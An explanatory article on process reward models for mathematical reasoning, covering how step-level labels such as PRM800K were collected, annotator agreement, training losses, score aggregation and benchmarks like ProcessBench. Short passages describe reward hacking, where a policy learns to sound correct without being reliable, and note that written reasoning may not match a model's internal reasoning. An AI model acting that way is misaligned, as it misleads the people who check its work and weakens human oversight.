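# Process reward models and step-level labels for mathematical reasoning

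## What a step-level reward is

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, most often to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores the solution as a whole and learns only from whether final answers were right. Researchers developed both because language models make mistakes when they reason at length. PRMs also address the problem that a solution can reach a right answer through wrong steps.

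### How a language model writes a solution

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The same problem can therefore yield a different solution on each run, so researchers can sample many solutions and compare them.

The field takes much of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, where the policy is whatever chooses the next action. Here the policy is the language model and an action is the next step of the solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the policy receives the problem and the steps so far and returns one more step. Each step is one line, and the last line contains the answer. The reasoning trace is all the lines, including the answer.

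Treating a line as a step is a convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained the model to start a new line for every step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues split the model's text at blank lines. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), other researchers score every token, merge neighbouring steps, or use the model's own confidence to decide where a step ends. A step may therefore contain a single multiplication or a paragraph of algebra.

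Two datasets, GSM8K and MATH, recur throughout this literature. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which contains 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 high-school competition problems with answers in a fixed format that a program can check.

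Early results conflicted on whether writing out steps helps. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when writing a solution before answering than when answering directly. Later the same year, Cobbe and colleagues found the opposite on the easier GSM8K problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly.

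### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Take the problem 12 × 15 − 30. The answer is 150, because 12 × 15 is 180. Suppose a model writes:

- Step 1: 12 × 15 = 190
- Step 2: 190 − 30 = 150

Both lines are false, but the second error cancels the first, so the solution ends on the right number. A final-answer label records only whether the answer matches the reference, so this solution gets the label "correct". A first-error label gives the position of the first wrong step, here step 1, or indicates that there is none. Outcome supervision means training on final-answer labels, and process supervision means training on step-level labels.

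Uesato and colleagues printed a solution like this from a model they had trained by rewarding right answers. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", that there are "2 days in a day", and that the total is 12, which is correct. They chose this example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

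Final-answer labels are also limited when the answer is wrong, because they do not show where the solution went wrong. The model trained on them has to work that out. Lightman and colleagues point out that this gets worse as problems get harder, because if most sampled solutions contain an error, one more "incorrect" label carries little information.

Labeling stops at the first error because the steps after it can be hard to grade. If step 2 in the example were "190 − 30 = 160", the subtraction would be correct, but it would start from a wrong number and lead to a wrong answer, and it is unclear whether a grader should pass it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of single steps after an error as ill-defined, and therefore labels prefixes, meaning the problem plus all the steps up to some point. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.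 Uesato and colleagues had done much the same when they marked every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. However, a first-error label doesn't record later mistakes, so in the original example it would be the same whether or not the second line contained its own mistake.

An ORM and a PRM differ more in their labels than in the form of their output. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained also produced a prediction after every step, but every step in a solution had the same training target, which was whether the final answer matched the reference answer. For the two false lines above, an ORM of this kind would be trained on the labels "correct, correct", while their PRM, which used human judgements of the steps, would be trained on "incorrect, incorrect".

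### What people do with the scores

A program can check an answer with very little computation if someone has supplied a reference answer, but new problems don't have one. A reward model is a learned substitute for this check. It takes in a problem and all or part of a solution, and returns a number meant to track quality.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. Cobbe and colleagues built an early version for GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a "verifier" (now called an ORM) to predict the label. On each test problem they sampled another 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked first. They acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct had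 flawed reasoning.

A PRM scores each step of a solution, but best-of-N needs a single score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, treating each as the probability that the step is correct. A solution with two steps scored 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.45, and one very low step score is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The usual baseline for best-of-N is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which needs no reward model. It samples N solutions and returns the most common final answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this works because different valid lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on arithmetic problems for all four models tested.

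Majority voting is a hard baseline to beat. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a model with 7 billion parameters. Majority voting got 87.1% of MATH problems right, and at least one of the eight solutions had the right answer for 92.0% of them. A reward model that picks one of the eight can't score above 92.0%, so it can beat voting by at most 4.9 points. On GSM8K, the figures were 96.7% and 98.1%, so the most it could gain is 1.4 points.

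Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out proofs and essays. It also fails when the policy makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right. A good reward model can help in that case. Lightman and colleagues report that their PRM regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the policy solved only a few percent of the time. But taking more samples also gives a reward model more chances to be wrong. The 6-billion-parameter verifier of Cobbe and colleagues improved as the number of samples rose to 400 and then got worse, which they attribute to incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

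Reinforcement learning is the other main use. The policy writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training adjusts the policy to make high-reward solutions more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(x, y)]$ over problems $x$ and the policy's solutions $y$. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for mathematics in which $R$ comes from an automatic comparison with a known answer, with one reward for the whole solution. Under that arrangement, the two false lines about 12 × 15 − 30 receive full reward, and training makes both more likely.

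With a PRM, the training procedure can give a reward at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as the reward the logarithm of the probability that the PRM assigns to the step being correct. The reward is zero when this probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so the penalty is applied at the doubtful step itself.

Errors in the reward model matter more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N, because reinforcement learning changes the policy towards whatever scores well. In best-of-N, the policy stays the same, so a misjudged step leads to only one bad choice. According to the textbook, if a PRM rewards steps for looking plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

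### Three things a step label can mean

So far "correct" has done duty for several ideas, and the literature often lets it. A label may concern validity: is the step right, given the problem and the steps before it? It may concern usefulness, that is, whether the step brings the solution closer to the answer. Or it may concern value, the probability that a particular policy, continuing from this point, ends on the correct answer. For a problem $x$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the value is

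$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t).$$

Some possible opening lines of a solution to 12 × 15 − 30 show how these differ. The last column is a guess at how typical policies would behave.

| Opening step | Valid? | Useful? | Chance of still reaching 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180 | yes | yes | high |
| 12 × 15 = 15 × 12 | yes | no | about the same as before the step |
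| 12 × 15 = 13.5² − 1.5² | yes | hardly | lower, if the policy is bad at squaring decimals |
| 12 × 15 = 190 | no | no | low for a policy that never looks back, higher for one that rechecks its work |

A step's validity doesn't depend on which policy continues the solution, but its value does. This causes a problem in the last row, because a policy that often corrects its own errors gives a false step a high value, and the value rises as the policy gets better at correcting them. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they labelled steps by sampling eight continuations of each. In one version, they counted a step as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer, so "12 × 15 = 190" is labelled correct even if only one continuation fixes the error.

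Usefulness is harder to define, and researchers tend to treat it as part of validity or value. The labelling instructions for PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, reserve "positive" for a step that is correct and also makes progress. Liu and colleagues mention an approach that measures progress as an "advantage", roughly the amount by which a step raises or lowers the value. Some definitions mix validity and value. Uesato and colleagues, for example, counted a step as a major mistake if what it stated was incorrect, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it.

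Researchers use the name PRM for all these kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues want to keep it for models that judge the current step, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also defines a PRM by the correctness of steps, but notes that others use the term for value models. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way, defining the quality of a step as the probability $q_t$ above. The textbook's PRM estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows a PRM to judge correctness, plausibility or progress.

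A step score is hard to interpret without knowing which labels the PRM was trained on. Suppose one PRM gives the step "12 × 15 = 190" a score of 0.02 and another gives it 0.6. Both scores may be accurate if the first PRM learned to predict whether a step is valid and the second learned to predict whether a policy that usually rechecks its work will go on to reach the correct answer.

Validity also interested people concerned with oversight, the human supervision of AI systems whose aims may be unknown, because a person can check a step without knowing those aims. Anyone who can multiply can see that a step giving 12 × 15 as 190 is wrong. Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding reasoning that people endorse is inherently safer than rewarding results, but Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that the written steps may not match the reasoning inside the network.

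## How people label the steps of a solution

Two research groups set the pattern for having people grade written reasoning line by line. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators for one judgement per solution in 2022, while Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked for one per step in 2023 and released about 800,000 of these step judgements as PRM800K. The groups defined a bad step differently, but both gave their annotators help that would not be available for a problem with no known answer.

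### One mark per solution

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a GSM8K problem, the dataset's worked solution, and the policy's solution, and asked them to identify the first "major mistake", if there was one. Major mistakes included false statements and true ones that followed a wrong plan, which a later step would have to undo to reach the right answer. For example, a solution to 12 × 15 − 30 might find 180 and then continue "180 ÷ 30 = 6". The arithmetic is right, but the solution can't reach 150 unless a later step discards the 6.

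Each mark determined the label of every step in the solution. The training set had 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, so one human judgement produced about six labels. PRM800K's labellers rated steps one at a time, so comparing the two datasets by label count overstates the relative amount of human judgement in the smaller one.

Uesato and colleagues had a small budget, so they chose only hard problems, those on which the policy's most common answer was wrong. Annotators marked three solutions to each problem, and these still included both right and wrong solutions.

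Finding people who could do the work was difficult. The researchers tested 91 candidates on four solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, and admitted the 21 who identified it correctly in at least three. They collected duplicate labels for a fifth of the training problems and dropped every annotator who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. They checked the disagreements by hand and found that these annotators had typically made errors. Dropping them removed four of the 21 annotators and 21% of the training data, which cut the set from 675 problems to 530.

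The researchers at first also asked annotators to write a corrected version of the wrong step, but they gave this up. Some corrections stated a result before the calculation that produced it, which is hard for a model that writes from left to right. Others pulled the solution back towards the reference solution when the policy had been following a different, valid route. They also had no easy way to measure whether two people's corrections agreed.

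### One rating per step

PRM800K's labellers rated each step positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Under Lightman and colleagues' labelling rules, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in its context, and contains only easily verified computations. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

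A step can be labelled negative without being false. OpenAI published its full instructions to labellers along with the data. The instructions for the second, larger phase call the three ratings "Great", "Okay" and "Bad". A labeller should need no more than about 30 seconds to verify a Great step. A step that takes pencil and paper to check is Bad, because it isn't explained well enough. Steps that wander off topic or go in circles are also Bad. A step that tries an approach that later fails can still be Great, as long as the failure wasn't obvious from the start.

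The line between Great and Okay is partly a matter of taste. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000, and the policy lists 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, one power per step. The first few steps are Great because they help reveal the pattern. After a while the policy is stalling. Under the instructions, the labeller should switch to Okay somewhere between the 6th power and the 10th, and can choose the exact point.

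Omissions are awkward for any scheme that labels single steps. One example in the instructions solves x² + x = 0 in three lines. The first rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, the second divides by x to get x + 1 = 0 if x is not 0, and the third gives the answer x = −1. The solution misses x = 0, but neither of the first two lines is false. Labellers were to rate the first line Great, the second Great or Okay, and the answer Bad, although a teacher would probably say that the solution went wrong at the second line.

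Lightman and colleagues define the neutral label inconsistently. In their main text, it marks ambiguous steps, which are either subtly misleading or technically valid but poor suggestions. They allowed the label so that they could decide later whether to count such steps as positive or negative. In the labelling rules, a neutral step is a correct step that makes no progress. Anyone reusing PRM800K as a record of validity can probably count both positive (+1) and neutral (0) steps as valid. The −1 labels are more of a problem because they cover both false steps and true steps that the policy explained badly.

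### An example: the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000

The repository for *PRM800K* contains one annotated solution with comments. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Since 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains the factor 2 eighteen times and 5 four times, the answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000. The policy's solution has 16 steps.

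| Step | What the policy wrote, in short | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It wants the largest integer that divides both numbers | 0 |
| 2 | One way is to factor both numbers into primes and compare | 0 |
| 3 | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 |
| 4–14 | The prime factors of 20!, and the rule for combining the two factorisations | none |
| 15–16 | The lowest powers are 2⁹ and 5⁴, so the answer is 320,000 | none |

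Step 1 gets a 0 because it only restates the problem. According to the comment in the repository, it isn't incorrect but makes no progress. Step 2 also gets a 0, although it names the method the rest of the solution uses. Under the instructions, setting a direction counts as a contribution, so another labeller could reasonably have given it +1.

Step 3 is false. The second equality holds, but 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, so the policy has factorised the wrong number. The labeller then rated four other versions of step 3 that the policy had produced. One made the same mistake using a factor tree and got −1. The other three only proposed a method or a fact to use and got 0, and the task ended there.

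Steps 4 to 14 contain no false statement. The policy counts the prime factors of 20! correctly and gives the right rule for finding a greatest common factor. It doesn't use the bad factorisation again until step 15, and it ends with a "common factor" larger than one of the two numbers. None of these 13 steps has a rating.

### Why labelling stops at the first error

In phase 1 of OpenAI's labelling, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several alternatives at every step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every alternative was negative, the labeller could write a step. This process was slow. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps or repeatedly needed labellers to write steps, and the alternatives were often nearly identical. For phase 2, OpenAI instead sampled complete solutions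 in advance and ended the task at the first negative step.

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for labeling steps only up to the first mistake. The first is that it simplifies the comparison between step labels and final-answer labels. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels add only its position. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a larger advantage. The second reason is labeling effort. A person with no answer to check against already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its position takes little extra work.

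Later researchers have kept the convention mainly because steps after an error are hard to grade, as Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. In the example above, a labeller could easily have graded steps 4 to 14, since they don't depend on step 3. Step 15 is harder to grade because it applies the right rule to the wrong numbers.

The convention leaves most self-correction unlabelled. OpenAI's instructions allowed labellers to rate a step Great if it pointed out an earlier error. But if the task ends at the first error a labeller finds, such a step gets a rating only when the labeller overlooked that error. This mattered little for the models of 2023 but became a serious gap once models routinely corrected themselves.

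### Choosing which solutions to label

Most of a policy's wrong solutions contain obvious errors, and a reward model learns little from another label on an error it already recognises. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current PRM scored highly but whose final answer didn't match the reference. In each such solution the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, provided the reference answer is right and the program that compares answers has made no mistake. (The program does make some. OpenAI designed it to be conservative, and it sometimes rejects correct answers.)

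Phase 2 ran in ten rounds, called generations. In each one, the researchers sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with the latest PRM, sent the highest-ranked wrong ones to the labellers, and retrained the PRM on the new labels. This is a form of active learning, in which the model being trained helps choose which data to label. A wrong solution could be "convincing" enough to be chosen and still get a low score. The solution about 20! comes from one of the last generations, and the PRM scored it at only 0.011.

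Over both phases, labellers gave 1,085,590 ratings on 101,599 solutions. Before training, the researchers discarded ratings used only for quality control and those from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete. This left about 800,000 ratings on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Of these problems, 4,500 come from the official MATH test set, so only the other 500 test problems give a fair test of a model trained on PRM800K.

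The selection had a large effect on the balance of the data, as the percentages from Lightman and colleagues show:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps rated correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 1 has a larger share of correct endings than phase 2 but a smaller share of correct steps because the labelling procedures differed. In phase 1, the rejected alternatives count as incorrect steps, but the solution never continued from them, so most solutions still ended correctly. In phase 2, a typical solution contributes several correct steps and then the incorrect one at which the labeller stopped.

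The second column also shows a weakness of the phase 2 procedure, which selected solutions with wrong answers. By design, it passed over solutions that reach a right answer through wrong steps, apart from a few that the researchers added by hand or that the answer checker misjudged. Nearly all the false steps that a PRM learns from in PRM800K therefore come from solutions that a final-answer check would have rejected anyway, though the PRM may still learn to recognise false steps wherever they occur.

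Lightman and colleagues estimate that active learning made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. They could not afford to collect a second human dataset for comparison, so they ran a simulation with small models, using their largest PRM instead of people to label solutions. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. They then built training sets from the scored solutions, with 80% being the most convincing wrong-answer solutions and 20% the most convincing of the rest. They trained reward models on sets of different sizes, chosen either this way or at random, fitted a line to each series of results, and compared the slopes.

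The simulation left out the most distinctive part of the real procedure, its repeated retraining. When the researchers tried retraining the small PRM between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the results were no better. The 2.6 figure is therefore evidence for one round of selection with a model as labeller, and only indirect evidence about ten rounds with people. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) described the selected data as "a little bit better, but not a lot better" than the random data.

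Looking for wrong answers also requires a reference answer for every problem. Duan and colleagues avoid this requirement by selecting solutions by uncertainty. Their PRM has several separate output layers that each score every step. They send a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average score is not close to 0 or 1, or the layers disagree too much. The labeller was a language model, QwQ-32B, and the pool contained 100,000 solutions. With half of the labels, their PRM was as good at finding first errors as one trained on all of them. This factor of two is similar to 2.6, but the two studies used different labellers and measured different things, so the similarity doesn't show much.

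### How often annotators agree

After removing the weakest annotators, Uesato and colleagues measured 92% agreement on where the first major mistake occurred. They note that this figure is slightly too high, because they had used the same solutions to decide whom to remove.

They also had pairs of annotators check solutions with correct final answers, in order to measure trace error, the share of such solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Here the annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution was free of errors. That sounds nearly as good, but most of these solutions were fine, so two people who marked a few of them at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

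$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.915 for the position of the first mistake in the training data and 0.34 for the solutions with correct answers. The lower value implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement on those solutions.

Disagreement between annotators affects the results considerably. For the policy with the lowest trace error, Uesato and colleagues report an average of 3.4%. The figure is 6.8% if one annotator's objection is enough to count a solution as flawed, and 0.0% if both have to agree, because the two annotators never agreed that any of the 200 solutions was flawed. Some objections were also trivial. The researchers printed five solutions, picked at random from those with a correct answer and a step marked wrong. In one of them, the annotator had objected to a blank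 line, and the researchers would have accepted the solution themselves.

OpenAI screened its PRM800K labellers with 30 questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. It also mixed further solutions with known labels into each generation. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers from the threshold that up to 25% of the annotations may be wrong, and concludes that the dataset's reliability is not guaranteed. The conclusion is fair, but 25% isn't a good estimate of the error rate. The threshold was the minimum for admission, so the average labeller presumably did better, and a disagreement over whether a step deserves +1 or 0 may be harmless. The error rate could also exceed 25%, because a person who passes a short test can still make more mistakes over months of work.

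### Labelling with the answer to hand

DeepMind gave its annotators a full reference solution. OpenAI gave its annotators only the correct final answer, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want a worked solution to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. The corrections that Uesato and colleagues abandoned suggest that this worry was reasonable. Lightman and colleagues still provided the final answer because it can help annotators sort out their own misunderstandings.

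This help improves the labels but makes them less informative about how well people can check reasoning unaided. A labeller who knows that the greatest common factor is 40,000 has an extra reason to doubt a factorisation that leads to a different answer. In phase 2, about 87% of solutions reached a wrong answer, so a labeller could expect an error before reading the solution.

The gap in agreement at DeepMind may also be partly due to annotators knowing whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap to the errors themselves, which they found to be fairly clear-cut in solutions with wrong answers and often subtle in solutions with right ones. But annotators who know the answer is wrong also have a reason to keep looking until they find an error, while those who know it is right have a reason to stop. Both explanations fit the figures. Separating them would require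 labeling the same solutions with and without the answer, which neither group did.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a set of human step labels for testing reward models on harder, open-ended problems. Its annotators also had official solutions to refer to, even though most had advanced graduate training in mathematics.

### What the labels cost, and what followed

Lightman and colleagues needed people who could follow competition mathematics. In his talk, Lightman said that they hired doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted work like a teaching assistant's, for slightly more pay. He called a million labels "really expensive" without giving a sum, and said that the team had only one attempt at full scale. The cost of human data also grows in proportion to the amount, and harder problems require people who are harder to find.

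In the repository's example, the labeller spent 278 seconds on one solution and gave seven ratings, or about 40 seconds each. At that rate, the 1,085,590 raw labels would take around 12,000 hours. This is a rough estimate from only one solution, and it could easily be off by a factor of two or three. For comparison, the much smaller *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, with three rounds of review after the first labelling.

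In principle, step labels suit proofs well, because a person can check each line and no final answer is needed. Lightman made this point in response to an audience question, but added that people who can judge solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad are hard to find and expensive.

Probably because of these costs, researchers have reused PRM800K or turned to other sources of labels. Duan and colleagues used a model to label the steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* draws its step labels from logical planning problems. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 400,000 samples, about 345,000 of them from PRM800K.

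Pala and colleagues wanted separate labels for mathematical errors, for inconsistency with the problem or with earlier steps, and for whether a step is both free of errors and the best way forward. The human ratings were enough to label the good steps, with +1 read as correct and optimal and 0 as correct but suboptimal. A −1 doesn't show what kind of fault the labeller found, so they used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to identify it. Where the model found nothing wrong with a step that a person had rated −1, they dropped the sample. This helps protect the dataset from the model's mistakes, but it also removes any error that the person saw and the model missed, and those may be the errors that make human labels worth paying for.

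## Training a process reward model and testing it

Training a PRM is simple compared with collecting its labels. Researchers take a language model that can already do mathematics, change what it outputs at the end of each step, and train it to match the labels. Testing the PRM is harder because the most common test checks only final answers.

### The model and its loss

At every token, a language model computes a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The model's last part, the language modelling head, turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. Zhang and colleagues replaced this head with two small layers that output a score, which they read at the last token of each step. Gadetsky and colleagues put a special marker after each step, read two numbers there, and converted them into the probabilities that the step is correct or wrong. Lightman and colleagues kept the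 original head and trained the model to predict one extra token that stands for positive, negative or neutral.

In all three designs, the PRM processes the solution in a single left-to-right pass and scores every step along the way. Each score therefore depends on the problem and the steps up to that point, not on later steps.

Let $r_t$ be the probability that the PRM gives to step $t$ being correct. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $j$ the position of the first wrong one, with $j = T+1$ if there is none. The training objective that Gadetsky and colleagues write out for labelled data amounts to minimising

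$$L = -\sum_{t<j} \log r_t \;-\; \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log(1 - r_j).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[j \le T]$ is 1 if the solution contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. This is a cross-entropy loss, in which each labelled step adds the negative logarithm of the probability the PRM gave the right label.

Suppose a solution has four steps, the first error is in step 3, and the PRM's scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The loss leaves out step 4, which comes after the first error. Using natural logarithms, it is −log 0.9 − log 0.8 − log(1 − 0.6), or about 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.92 = 1.25. Most of the loss comes from step 3, so training mainly pushes that step's score down.

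Masking means leaving the steps after the first error, which are hard to grade, out of training. Zhang and colleagues masked these steps to avoid confusing the model. But the PRM then never gets a target for text that follows a mistake, so its scores there are extrapolations, and a high score after a very low one means little.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on PRM800K and counted neutral labels as correct. They also removed every training problem that appeared in their own test, which matters because PRM800K includes most of the MATH test set. When a label is a fraction rather than a yes or no, Zhang and colleagues use the squared difference between score and label as the loss. Lightman and colleagues needed low learning rates to keep training stable, since judging steps is a very different task from predicting the next word.

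### Turning step scores into one score

The two common ways to combine step scores are to multiply them or to take the lowest. A third is to use only the score of the last step. They can disagree about which of two solutions is better:

| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: thirty steps, all scored 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| B: ten steps, nine scored 0.99 and one in the middle scored 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

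Solution B scores slightly higher by the product, although the PRM rates one of its steps as more likely wrong than right. Using the minimum reverses the order. The last-step score does not include the doubtful step.

The product has the best theoretical justification. Because of masking, the PRM learns only from steps whose predecessors are all correct, so $r_t$ estimates the probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. If 0.97 is an accurate estimate, solution A has a 60% chance of containing a mistake somewhere. But if 0.97 is just the score this PRM gives any step in which it detects no error, the product penalises A for its length. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

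"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared four ways of scoring a solution from its step scores, and the choice hardly mattered. Each method selected the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. When neutral steps counted as positive, the product of the step scores gave 78.2% correct answers and the minimum gave 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The best and worst variants differ by four problems, which is too few to recommend one over another.

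Using the last step's score makes more sense when the scores are values, meaning estimates of the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Suppose the values after three steps are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. The first two are lower because the outcome was still open, and the last already accounts for the earlier steps. Their product, 0.40, isn't the probability of anything useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last-step score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on judgements of the steps themselves.

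Their results only partly support this. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks when each PRM chose among eight solutions. Math-Shepherd is a public dataset of Monte Carlo labels.

| PRM | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| The original Math-Shepherd PRM | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
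| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

The second row fits the recommendation, but the third doesn't, even though its PRM also learned from Monte Carlo labels. The second row's advantage also disappeared when a larger policy wrote the solutions. The argument about values is sound, but its practical effect is inconsistent and about one percentage point in size.

### Two tests of a PRM

Best-of-N can also be used to test a PRM. A program checks the final answer of each solution the PRM picks, and the score is the percentage of problems answered correctly. This test is cheap because nobody has to label steps, and it measures something users want.

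How a PRM compares with majority voting depends on the policy that wrote the solutions as well as on the PRM. Zhang and colleagues released PRMs with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. When a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight solutions per problem, the smaller PRM averaged 67.6% and majority voting 66.2%. With a 72-billion-parameter policy, the same PRM averaged 69.9% and majority voting 70.2%.

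ProcessBench tests the step judgements directly. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections of mostly competition and olympiad problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model under test must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none.

In one test case, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. A PRM correctly identifies the third step as the error if it scores the first two steps above a threshold and the third below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. For PRMs whose scores are on another scale, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of the test,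 which gives those PRMs a small advantage on that part.

Zheng and colleagues report two accuracies. One is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the model finds the exact position of the first error, and the other is the percentage of sound solutions that it passes as sound. They combine these with the harmonic mean, which they call F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the paper's own PRM, trained on PRM800K, had an accuracy of 53.1% on solutions with errors and 95.3% on correct solutions. The harmonic mean of the two is 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2, while the ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower accuracy, and it gives a model that marks every solution correct a score of 0 instead of 50.

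The labels come from people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who could see the reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and fifth if the first three disagreed. They discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the total. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%. Discarding solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also makes the test easier than checking a policy's unfiltered solutions.

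### Why best-of-N misleads

Best-of-N gives credit for right answers, while a PRM is meant to judge steps. This would be harmless if right answers always came from right steps. In ProcessBench, annotators found an error in the following shares of the solutions with correct answers:

| Source of the problems | Correct answer but at least one wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
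| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

Zhang and colleagues manually checked correct-answer solutions from a single policy and found the same rise from easy to hard problems. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, and such gaps are easier to leave in an olympiad solution than in a grade-school one. The high figures therefore don't mean that half of these solutions contain a false calculation.

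On hard problems, best-of-N evaluation can penalise a PRM for correctly detecting a false step. If the PRM gives a low score to a solution that has a false step but a right answer, and then picks one with a wrong answer, best-of-N counts this as a failure. A PRM that missed the false step would have picked the first solution and been counted as successful.

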